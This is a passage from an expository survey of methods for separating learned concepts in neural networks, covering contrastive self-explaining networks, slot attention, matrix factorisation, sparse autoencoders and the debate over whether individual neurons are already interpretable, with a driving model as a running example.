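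Sparsity favours a mixture here because a junction with a sign needs two active units if each concept has its own unit, but only one if a single unit stands for "junction with a sign". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, reconstruction can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together.

Pairs of images could solve the problem with signs, because two junctions can differ in whether they have a sign. The driving data could have supplied pairs of neighbouring frames, since each image was the last frame of a five-second clip. But few of these pairs would isolate a single change, because nearly every object shifts between frames when the camera is in a moving car.

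## Have later self-explaining networks separated the concepts?

Street scenes violate most of the assumptions behind the proofs, but a training term can still make separate concepts more likely, though not guaranteed. Several successors to SENN add such terms, and Sawada and Nakamura tested one of the first on the driving data.

### Contrastive training on street scenes

Sawada and Nakamura's *contrastive SENN*, or C-SENN, keeps SENN's classification and stability terms and replaces the discriminator with two new losses. It has 21 units, as many as the dataset has labelled concepts, but learns them all without concept labels.

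The *supervised contrastive loss* gives images with the same action labels similar concept values. For an image i and another image p with the same labels, the penalty is

−ln [exp(cᵢ·cₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(cᵢ·cₐ/τ)]

where cᵢ is the list of concept values for image i, the sum runs over all other images, and τ is a constant. The penalty is low when cᵢ resembles cₚ more than it resembles the concept values of images with other labels.

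The *Barlow Twins loss* compares each image with a masked copy. An object detector draws boxes around the objects, and white noise replaces everything outside the boxes, apart from a small margin. Let Rⱼₖ be the correlation between unit j on the original images and unit k on the masked ones. The loss is

Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ≠ₖ Rⱼₖ²

The first sum encourages each unit to keep its value when the background disappears. The second discourages correlations between different units.

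Here are the F1 scores for the four actions:

| Model | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept layer | 0.540 | 0.666 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.367 |
| Modified SENN | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| Labelled bottleneck | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 |
| C-SENN | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 0.618 |

C-SENN clearly improved on the modified SENN. Its lead over the labelled bottleneck is only 0.008, and each model was ahead on two actions, so they are best regarded as tied. That is still a good result for a model without concept labels. The earlier model that combined labelled and unsupervised concepts scored higher, at 0.658. (Other researchers have also added an unlabelled "residual" to an incomplete set of labelled concepts, an approach that *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* develops further.)

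C-SENN's units were nearly uncorrelated with one another, but they also correlated only weakly with the 21 human labels. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such units could reveal concepts annotators overlooked. As in the bird experiment, however, a weak match can also mean that a labelled concept is spread over several units.

With the contrastive loss alone, the Grad-CAM map for one unit highlighted traffic signals and signs. With both losses, the highlighted regions were smaller, and one unit responded to a traffic signal. Another highlighted the right side of each object, which Sawada and Nakamura consider useful for deciding whether to turn right. People can describe that feature, but it doesn't distinguish a car from a sign. When Sawada and Nakamura averaged the maps within each detected box, they found that units still highlighted several objects, and they left this problem to future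 research.

They also varied the number of units. The maps covered larger areas with 10 units than with 21, which fits the idea that a shortage of units contributes to mixing. But the comparison uses a single image, and a smaller area doesn't necessarily contain fewer concepts.

### Why uncorrelated units can still be mixtures

The contrastive loss depends on the concept values only through the products cᵢ·cₚ. Rotating the whole concept space changes the units but none of these products, so a code that separates the concepts has the same loss as a rotated one that mixes them. The loss may even encourage merging concepts. If one scene requires stopping because of a red light and another because of a car, the loss makes the two scenes' concept values more alike.

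Removing correlations doesn't solve the problem either, because a rotation can leave uncorrelated concepts uncorrelated. When the concepts are correlated, the Barlow Twins loss can even favour the mixture. Let r stand for red lights and s for waiting cars, each scaled to have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that masking doesn't change their values. With a unit for each, the second sum in the loss is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. If the units are instead r + s and r − s, the average of their product is

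average of r² − average of s² = 1 − 1 = 0

and the penalty disappears. Red lights and waiting cars do tend to appear together, so this loss could push a driving model away from separate units.

It is also debatable whether C-SENN learns its concepts without supervision. Its features and masks come from Faster R-CNN, which was trained on labelled bounding boxes. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) call this weak supervision in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* and argue that it is too specific to driving data to generalise. The masks also don't help separate a sign from a car, because they leave all the detected objects visible at once. They mainly train the network to ignore the background, which could make it harder to learn concepts such as a clear road or a missing lane.

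### Making each unit consistent

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, tried to discourage mixing more directly. Their network, BotCL, learns a prototype for each concept and compares it with the image features at every position. This produces a map of where the concept appears, and the map's total determines the unit's value. The final layer uses the same weights for every image, so BotCL can't shift the work from concepts to weights as a SENN can. Training includes a contrastive loss based on class labels and three further terms:

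- *Consistency* rewards a unit for highlighting regions with similar features in different images.
- *Distinctiveness* rewards different units for highlighting regions with different features.
- *Quantization* pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

Quantization discourages rotations, because a rotation turns zeros and ones into values such as 0.71 and 1.41. Quantization still allows scrambled codes that use only 0 and 1. The consistency term penalises a unit that highlights a sign in one image and a car in the next. But BotCL combines the features of all the regions a unit highlights in an image, so a unit that always highlights a sign and a car together can be perfectly consistent.

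To measure mixing, Wang and colleagues generated images containing 15 kinds of shape. Combinations of five of the shapes determined the classes, and the other ten were distractions. *Purity* is high when each concept covers a single shape, and *completeness* is high when a concept covers its shape wherever that shape appears. They compared BotCL with k-means, a standard clustering method, which grouped the image features without regard to the classes:

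| Method | Units | Purity | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | 5 | 0.453 | 0.618 | 0.835 |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.744 | 0.925 | 0.998 |
| k-means | 5 | 0.724 | 0.630 | 0.652 |
| k-means | 15 | 0.978 | 0.816 | 0.747 |

BotCL classified the images almost perfectly, but a single concept usually covered several shapes. K-means had purer concepts but much lower accuracy. BotCL's result is further evidence that a network can do its task well without separating the concepts. Both methods learned purer concepts when given more units, even though five units were enough to represent the five shapes that mattered.

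BotCL also worked on photographs. It identified 74.0% of birds correctly, compared with 64.2% for SENN and 73.1% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy fell with more than 200 classes, and training tended to fail with too many units, so adding units can help only to a limited extent.

In a user study, 30 people looked at the regions highlighted for each of BotCL's bird concepts and chose phrases to describe them, or "none of them". They found a suitable phrase 87% of the time, compared with 95% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Any two participants gave the same answer 53% of the time on average, close to the 60% for hand-marked regions. BotCL's concepts are therefore fairly easy to describe, but the study is weaker evidence that they are separate, because people may choose a phrase that fits only the most noticeable part of a mixture.

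### Replacing the autoencoder

The students who rebuilt SENN tried to separate its concepts by replacing the autoencoder with a β-VAE, which encourages independent units, and called the result DiSENN. DiSENN also offers a better way to inspect a concept, by varying a single unit and watching how the decoded picture changes. In examples from *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, one unit changed a digit's width and another changed its angle. But two concepts still overlapped in the explanation for a 7. The students concluded that DiSENN's explanations will improve only as fast as disentanglement research does.

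*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* describes a similar model with two variational autoencoders. The first receives the digit's label, so its code needs to record only the style, such as the slant. The second receives that style, so its concepts need to record only what identifies the digit. Accuracy was similar to SENN's, and the decoder still produced recognisable digits after small random changes to the concept values. However, the paper reports "no clear superiority" in the diversity of the concepts. This is understandable, because the design separates style from what identifies the digit, but relies on the β-VAE penalty alone to separate the concepts from one another.

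Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*, use a variational autoencoder to learn independent factors, and then learn which of them influence each concept that a task needs. The autoencoder's units therefore don't have to be the final concepts. The researchers tested the method on the synthetic images of dSprites and Shapes3D, so it is unclear whether the first step would work on photographs.

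### More informative or more stable concepts

Other successors to SENN improve the concepts without requiring them to be separate. Sarkar and colleagues made the concepts more informative by requiring that one small network can rebuild the image from them and another can reproduce the main network's prediction. In one version, a third must also predict from them whether the image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Like SENN's decoder, all three networks can undo a linear mixture, so none of these tasks favours separate units.

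Sarkar and colleagues then measured how far the learned concepts were from human labels:

| Model | Distance, animals | Distance, birds |
|---|---|---|
| SENN | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, no concept labels | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Labelled bottleneck | 0.91 | 1.17 |

The unsupervised model closed a quarter to a third of the gap between SENN and the labelled bottleneck. Example images suggest that many of its units represented classes or groups of classes. On CIFAR-10 each unit corresponded to a single class, and on ImageNet one unit responded to the faces of tigers, cheetahs and cats. A unit for "cat" is easy to name, but it can combine separate concepts such as ears, fur and whiskers.

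Sinha and colleagues' self-explaining network is designed to learn concepts that stay the same when the style of the pictures changes, for instance from paintings to clip art. One loss encourages similar concept values for altered copies of the same picture. Two others do the same for pictures of the same class, within a style and across styles. After training mostly on art, the network recognised 58.7% of objects in clip art, compared with 52.5% for SENN and 48.5% for DiSENN. These comparisons need some caution because the paper reports exactly the same accuracy for Sawada and Nakamura's design as for an ordinary network in all twelve tests on this dataset, which would be very unlikely for two separately trained models.

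Sinha and colleagues also report a *fidelity score*, which measures how much the active concepts overlap between two images of the same class. On MNIST digits, their network scored 0.94, compared with 0.81 for SENN. But a network with one unit per class, each mixing everything typical of that class, could score a perfect 1. One unit in Sinha and colleagues' network responded to both aeroplanes and oddly shaped cars, and they interpreted it as a concept of wings.

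### Splitting a scene into objects

A different approach is to divide the picture into objects before looking for concepts. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the most widely used method. A *slot* is a list of numbers that should describe one object. The slots start with random values, and an ordinary image network supplies a list of features for every position in the picture. *Slot attention* then repeats four steps, usually three times:

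1. Calculate how well each slot matches the features at each position.
2. At each position, convert the matches into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
3. For each slot, average the features of all positions, weighted by the slot's shares.
4. Use this average to update the slot.

The second step makes the slots compete. In a picture with just two positions, one on a car and one on a sign, slot A might match the car with a score of 2 and the sign with a score of 0, while slot B does the reverse. Step 2 then gives slot A a share of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 of the car and 0.12 of the sign. Slot A's average is therefore mostly car, so it will usually match the car better in the next round, and slot B will move towards the sign.

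During training, a decoder turns each slot into a partial picture with a mask, and the masked pictures together must rebuild the image. This design gives whole slots, rather than single units, something close to the disjoint effects that some of the separation proofs assume.

Locatello and colleagues measured how closely the network's grouping of pixels matched the true outlines, where 100% is a perfect match. The network scored 98.8% on rendered scenes with up to six simple solids and 91.3% on flat coloured shapes. A version that replaced slot attention with an ordinary network scored about 60% on both.

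Slot attention can therefore separate a sign from a car, because they occupy different parts of the picture, but it can't separate an object's colour from its shape. Colour and shape belong to the same pixels, so they end up in the same slot, and nothing in the four steps gives them separate numbers within it. The slots are also interchangeable. A car may be in slot 2 for one image and slot 5 for the next, so a SENN couldn't use a slot as a concept without a further step to recognise what it contains.

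### Slots in real photographs

Real photographs are harder for slot attention. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, observe that slot attention methods are too sensitive to low-level features and lack higher-level information about what an object is. DINOSAUR, a later version of slot attention, reduces this problem. Its decoder reconstructs features that DINO, another pretrained network, computes from the image, instead of the image itself (*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2026). DINO learned without labels. According to *QASA* (2026), reconstructing these features makes slot attention work better on real images.

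Someone usually also has to choose the number of slots. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) reports that these models fail by splitting one object into several or merging several into one. Merging would bring back the mixture of sign and car. The crowded driving clips would need many slots. *QASA* proposes a version that adapts the number, but *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (2026) still lists a fixed maximum among its limitations. It adds that compressing the slots removes fine detail, which matters for textured images.

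Movement in videos can provide further clues. Song, Keller and colleagues assume that only a few kinds of change happen at any moment, and they separate these changes without labels (*Unsupervised Representation Learning from Sparse Transformation Analysis*, 2024). Their tests included video from moving cars. However, the method separates kinds of change rather than kinds of object. A traffic sign and a traffic signal both stand still while the camera passes, so motion does little to tell them apart.

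### Do segmentation models make slots unnecessary?

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers no longer need slots to find objects. Modern segmentation models can outline the objects in a picture, and a network can then process each one separately. Researchers don't have to fix the number of objects beforehand.

A comparison of slot methods and segmentation models used synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects each. One score measures the average overlap between each object and its best-fitting mask. The best slot method, a refined DINOSAUR, scored 29.9% even after training on similar scenes. Without such training, a segmentation model called HQES scored 63.8% and the larger Segment Anything model scored 69.7%.

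This is strong evidence that segmentation is the better practical choice, but it doesn't show that a network can discover objects without labels, because HQES learned from about 151,000 images with outlined objects. These outlines are weaker labels than the named boxes used for C-SENN because they don't identify the objects, but they still teach the model the boundaries between objects.

A network must still determine which objects matter. Rubinstein and colleagues used the masks to classify objects against misleading backgrounds. This worked very well when the right mask was selected, but selecting it remains difficult. One of their selection scores uses the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't have, and they include it only to measure how useful the masks could be. Selection would be harder for a driving model, because several objects in a scene can affect the right action.

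### Separating properties within an object

Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Concept Binder*, tried to separate an object's properties as well. They start with slot attention, then use an earlier method called SysBinder to divide each slot into up to 16 *blocks*. Each block has its own small set of learned vectors, and SysBinder replaces the block's content with a weighted average of them. This restricts what a block can store and encourages it to specialise in one property, such as colour. They then cluster the contents of each block across many images. For a new object, they replace each block with the number of its nearest cluster, so the object becomes a short list of symbols.

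The images were rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. With only 20 labelled examples, a simple classifier predicted these properties from the symbols with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 79.1% from SysBinder's original values. With 2,000 examples, accuracy was 97.3% from the symbols and 98.9% from the original values, so the symbols lose little information and the classifier needs far fewer labels when it uses them.

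A harder test replaced the digits in sudoku puzzles with pictures of objects, so every yellow sphere might stand for 1, for example. A single misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. With ten example pictures per digit, the symbols allowed about 50% of the puzzles to be solved, compared with about 61% for a slot model trained on labelled properties.

The symbols are still not separate concepts, and both kinds of entanglement remain even in these simple scenes. Stammer and colleagues inspected the symbols that a classifier relied on and found one for "red or grey" and another for "small or blue". A single block mixed size with colour, with clusters for small objects, for blue objects and for red or grey ones. Grey also appeared in four different blocks.

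People can partly correct this by looking at example images and merging or deleting clusters. In the experiments, these corrections considerably increased the number of solved puzzles, especially when there were few examples per digit. Corrections from GPT-4 helped when there were few examples but did harm when there were more, because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and removed too much. Stammer and colleagues consider human inspection essential, since concepts learned without supervision may not match the ones people use.

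Merging and deleting can't split a cluster that already combines two properties. To split one, Stammer and colleagues suggest retraining the encoder with some human feedback. Such clusters could be more common in street scenes. Red appears on cars as well as on signs, but nearly every octagon in traffic is a red stop sign, so little in the training data would lead a network to learn the shape separately from the colour.

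## Can concepts be separated after a network has been trained?

Even when a network's units mix concepts, its activations often contain enough information to tell those concepts apart. Researchers can therefore leave a trained network unchanged and look for concept vectors in one of its layers. Without labels, they need a rule for choosing among sets of vectors, and most rules in use are based on something other than how well the vectors separate concepts.

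### Clusters and non-negative factors

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) describes ACE, an early method that cuts pictures of one class, such as police vans, into segments. ACE passes each segment through the network separately and groups the segments whose activations are close together. It then finds a direction for each group and tests whether moving the activations in that direction changes the score for the class.

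ACE would probably put cars and traffic signs into different groups, because they occupy different segments and look different. Like slot attention, it can't separate an object's colour from its shape. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) write in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* that ACE's results depend on good segments, which can't be guaranteed in medical images. They also note that the vectors for two unrelated concepts may point in nearly the same direction.

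*Non-negative matrix factorisation*, or NMF, doesn't need segments. At each position in a picture, a layer produces a list of values, one per filter, and in many networks none of these values is negative. ICE, which Zhang, Madumal and colleagues introduced in 2021, stacks the lists from many pictures of one class into a table Z. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write its objective as minimising

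‖Z − HᵀU‖²

Each row of U is a concept vector, and H records how strongly each concept is present at each position. Neither may contain negative numbers. The user chooses the number of concepts.

NMF doesn't allow negative numbers, which rules out some mixtures, such as a unit that subtracts size from redness, but not others. Suppose a layer has two filters, and a traffic signal produces the values (2, 1) while a car produces (1, 2). NMF can reconstruct both perfectly by using these two lists as its concept vectors, but it can do so equally well with (1, 0) and (0, 1). A signal is then two parts of the first vector and one part of the second, a car is the reverse, and both concepts respond to both objects. This ambiguity would disappear if one filter responded only to signals and the other only to cars, so NMF has the best chance of finding single concepts when each filter already responds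 mostly to one concept.

CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) also uses NMF, but can factor a concept again at an earlier layer. This helps if the network represents two things separately in its early layers and merges them later. The second factorisation can still be ambiguous in the same way as the first.

### Singular vectors and the police van

Graziani and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither segments nor positive values. Theirs has three steps:

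1. Apply a *singular value decomposition* to the layer's activations. This produces orthogonal directions, ordered by how much of the variation in the activations each one captures.
2. For each class, multiply an image's value along each direction by how fast the class score changes in that direction, and average over the images. Keep the directions for which this average stands out most from the other classes.
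3. Take the images with the highest values along each of these directions and cluster their activations. The average of each cluster becomes a concept vector.

Only the third step is meant to separate concepts. The first finds directions of large variation, which needn't be concepts. When two concepts often occur together, the leading direction tends to blend them, as it did in the calculation with signals and signs. The second step selects directions that matter to the network, but a blend can matter as much as a pure concept.

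Graziani and colleagues applied the method to Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet. The leading directions for "zebra" and "bubble" each seemed to stand for one thing, but the leading direction for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws. Clustering split it into two vectors, one for police logo graphics and one for dog fur.

That split was a favourable case because dogs and police vans seldom appear in the same picture. Suppose a direction responds equally to concepts a and b. If every strongly responding image contains just one of them, the images form one cluster near (1, 0) and another near (0, 1), and the clusters' averages are the right vectors. If the images contain both, they form a single cluster near (1, 1) and the concepts stay mixed. Graziani and colleagues also average each filter over the whole picture before the first step, so their method can't use location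 to distinguish a sign from a car. It would probably not have separated the driving model's mixed unit. The number of concepts also depends on how far apart the user decides two clusters must be to count separately.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a mixed unit by tracing which parts of the network activate it, instead of clustering the images that activate it. For each thing the unit responds to, the method identifies the part of the network involved and treats that part as feeding a separate "virtual" unit. In principle this could separate objects that appear together, provided the network processes them along different paths on the way to the unit.

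### One vector to write a concept, another to read it

Some apparent mixing comes from using the wrong vector. Suppose that a layer represents a picture as

α₁s₁ + α₂s₂

where α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of two concepts, with s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0.6, 0.8). These are *encoding directions*. If we try to measure the first concept by projecting onto s₁, we get α₁ + 0.6α₂, which responds to both concepts. The vector w₁ = (1, −0.75) gives α₁ exactly, because its product with s₁ is 1 and its product with s₂ is 0. It is the *decoding direction* for the first concept. The two kinds of direction coincide only when the encoding directions are orthogonal (and scaled to length 1).

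*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) learns encoding and decoding directions together without labels. The method fits a set of detectors, each with a decoding direction and a threshold, and favours solutions in which only a few detectors are on for any small patch of a picture. It then estimates the encoding directions from the detectors and the activations. It also tries to make the detectors uncertain in the same places as the network's predictions, which steers the search towards concepts that affect the output.

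This doesn't require concept vectors to be orthogonal, or the concepts to rebuild every detail of the activations. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that some of those details are just noise. On synthetic data, they recovered the true pairs of directions where earlier methods failed. On four families of image networks, their detectors often scored substantially higher on interpretability measures than those of other unsupervised methods. Having few detectors on per patch is still a form of sparsity, though, which can favour merging two concepts that occur together. This is less of a problem with patches than with whole pictures, since a small patch is less likely to contain both concepts.

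### What completeness guarantees

Kůr and colleagues describe many of these methods in the same terms. An encoder turns a layer's activations into concept values, a decoder rebuilds the activations, and the rest of the network makes its prediction from the rebuilt version. They define three errors:

- The *reconstruction error* is the difference between the original and rebuilt activations.
- The *fidelity error* is the difference between the original prediction and the one from the rebuilt activations.
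- The *completeness error* is the smallest error with which any function could recover the original prediction from the concept values.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L limits how fast the prediction can change as the activations change. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the concepts account for the predictions to within 0.2. A second guarantee concerns each concept's contribution to a prediction. If the decoder and the remaining layers are linear, apart from a constant, the contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the prediction from the rebuilt activations. ICE meets this condition when it explains a network's final layer.

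None of this favours separate concepts. As in a SENN, the decoder can undo any invertible linear mixture, so mixing the concepts changes none of the three errors, and the contributions still add up. The guarantees show that a set of concepts accounts for the network's output, but a completely entangled set can also have perfect completeness.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder usually has many more code units than the layer has units, so it can represent concepts that the network stores in superposition. It rebuilds a layer's activations a from code values cᵢ and concept vectors dᵢ. In its basic form, the loss is

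‖a − Σcᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣ|cᵢ|

Training typically keeps every dᵢ at length 1, which fixes the scale of the code values. Newer versions often drop the second term and keep only the k largest code values for each input.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with 512 units in its middle layer. A person rated how interpretable each unit was, from 0 to 14. The median score was 12 for the autoencoder's units and 0 for the model's own units, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about what they represented. The following year, researchers at Anthropic found a concept vector for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude. When they strengthened it, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

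Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The concepts also looked less precise on closer inspection. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a unit that seemed to mean "God" but might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

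### Absorption, random seeds and the missing list

One fault follows directly from the loss. Let s be the concept vector for "traffic sign" and t a vector for whatever is special about stop signs, both of length 1 and orthogonal. A scene with a stop sign has the activations s + t, because every stop sign is also a traffic sign. Compare two autoencoders, each with two units:

| Scene | Penalty with units for s and t | Penalty with units for s and (s + t)/√2 |
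|---|---|---|
| Other traffic sign | 1 | 1 |
| Stop sign | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |

Both autoencoders rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. It also uses one active unit for a stop sign instead of two, so it does better under a fixed limit on active units. Its unit for s seems to detect traffic signs in general but doesn't activate for stop signs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In language models, they found units that responded to words beginning with a particular letter but missed some of them. One unit for words beginning with S didn't respond to "short", which had its own unit.

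Sparse autoencoders can also learn different concepts when researchers repeat the training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed between runs. With about 131,000 code units on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the concepts appeared in both runs. Autoencoders that penalised the sum of the code values were more stable than those that kept the k largest. This disagreement between runs means that a single run can't provide a complete list of concepts. It doesn't prove that the concepts are mixtures, because each run could find a different part of a long list of real ones.

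A complete list of indivisible concepts may not exist. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested for both properties. To test completeness, they moved units from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these units improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. To test indivisibility, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the concept vectors of the first. It often split them into recognisable parts, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

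The Einstein unit isn't entangled by the usual definition, because a person can recognise and name Einstein. The example shows that a concept can have a name and still be divisible. Leask and colleagues reasonably recommend choosing the size of the autoencoder to suit the task, but someone who wants to know why a car braked has to know beforehand how fine a distinction matters.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

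If the units of a sparse autoencoder stood for clean concepts, they should be good at detecting them. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested this on two language models in *AxBench* (2025), using 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of autoencoder units. They measured how often a text that contained the concept would score higher than one that didn't, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Average score |
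|---|---|
| Unit with the matching description | 0.70 |
| Best unit, chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 |

The simplest method did best. The second row shows that many concepts did have a good unit but the description had pointed to a different one, so much of the failure was in the naming.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders on 113 classification datasets under difficult conditions where they might have an advantage, such as when examples were few or some labels were corrupted. Classifiers built on autoencoder units sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. A team at Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when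 detecting harmful requests. Linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while classifiers that used a few autoencoder units generalised less well.

Defenders reply that these are the wrong tests. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues accept the negative results but point out that a probe can find only a concept that somebody has already chosen and labelled. This is a strong reply where the aim is to find concepts without labels, but it doesn't answer the findings on absorption and random seeds, which concern discovery itself. Leo Gao agreed with Bushnaq's criticism about reconstruction but proposed also judging autoencoders by how well people can explain their units. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought nobody knew how to evaluate the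 quality of autoencoders and guessed they could be useful anyway.

### Repairs, and results on images

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) designed the *Matryoshka* sparse autoencoder to reduce absorption. It arranges its units in nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the activations using only its own units. If the smallest group has a unit for traffic signs but none for stop signs, the traffic-sign unit must also respond to stop signs, or the group will reconstruct the activations for those scenes poorly. Absorption fell, and reconstruction became slightly worse. However, feature hedging is worst when there are few units, as in the smallest group.

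Other proposals change what counts as a concept. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin argues that sparse autoencoders consistently fail to remove mixing because networks encode how concepts combine as well as which ones are present. Claflin therefore trains a separate component for each kind of information. Researchers at the company Goodfire let a concept occupy several dimensions instead of one. According to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam, the concept "rabbit" in an image network then occupies a small space, with the ears in one part and the face in another. This may describe the network better, but the ears and face still have to be separated within that space, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

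The evidence is mixed for image models, as it is for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and similar models. They scored each unit by how closely the images that activated it resembled one another, and the autoencoder units scored higher than the models' own units. This score would be low for a unit that mixed dogs with police vans, but it could still be high for one that mixed signs, signals and cars, because pictures of junctions look rather alike.

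In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on similar sets of images could also learn sharply different concepts. They made training much more stable by requiring each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps the vectors close to what the network has encountered. But if most of those activations come from places where several concepts occur together, the vectors may be stable but still mix those concepts.

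### Are single neurons clean already?

All these methods are based on the belief that a network's own units are too mixed to interpret directly. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire had helped establish this belief, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mistaken. Researchers in this debate call the units neurons, which in language models means the units in the middle of each feed-forward block.

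Cammarata's team audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They judged the positive and negative ends of each neuron, its *poles*, separately:

| Judgement | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. Counting positive and negative poles separately also makes the result more favourable, because a neuron that stands for one concept when positive and another when negative has two clean poles but is still an entangled unit in the usual sense.

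Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an older model. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. The closest comparison uses a new sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. Cammarata estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Even in this comparison, both the tools and the standard of judgement have changed.

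The essay's claims about image networks are the most relevant to the driving model. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, has a famous neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames and foxes' faces also activate it, while rounded shapes inhibit it. These cases make the new description convincing, because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to flames.

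Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same. In the last layer, the share of easily interpretable neurons rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 were all broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, and did not combine unrelated things. If this holds up, it weakens the case that a shortage of units causes arbitrary mixing in real image networks. The toy experiments on superposition correctly show what a network can do, but large networks may not usually behave that way.

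A V-shape is a property that all the images share. Other neurons in the essay are harder to see as single concepts. One began training as a detector of the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization* and counts the result as one job with offshoots. Nanda objects that this defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. The disagreement matters for driving because a unit that responds to signs, signals and cars ahead could count as having one job, "reasons to stop", and still not help to tell the three apart.

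In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text through only some of its components. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen components for each piece of text raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations by the neurons that caused them and by their effects. Most neurons had a single group or one group that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are mixed.

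The sparsity result may be less reassuring for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or part of a word) if its loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Someone explaining a single prediction therefore has more neurons to examine in the largest model, though this doesn't show that any one neuron is mixed.

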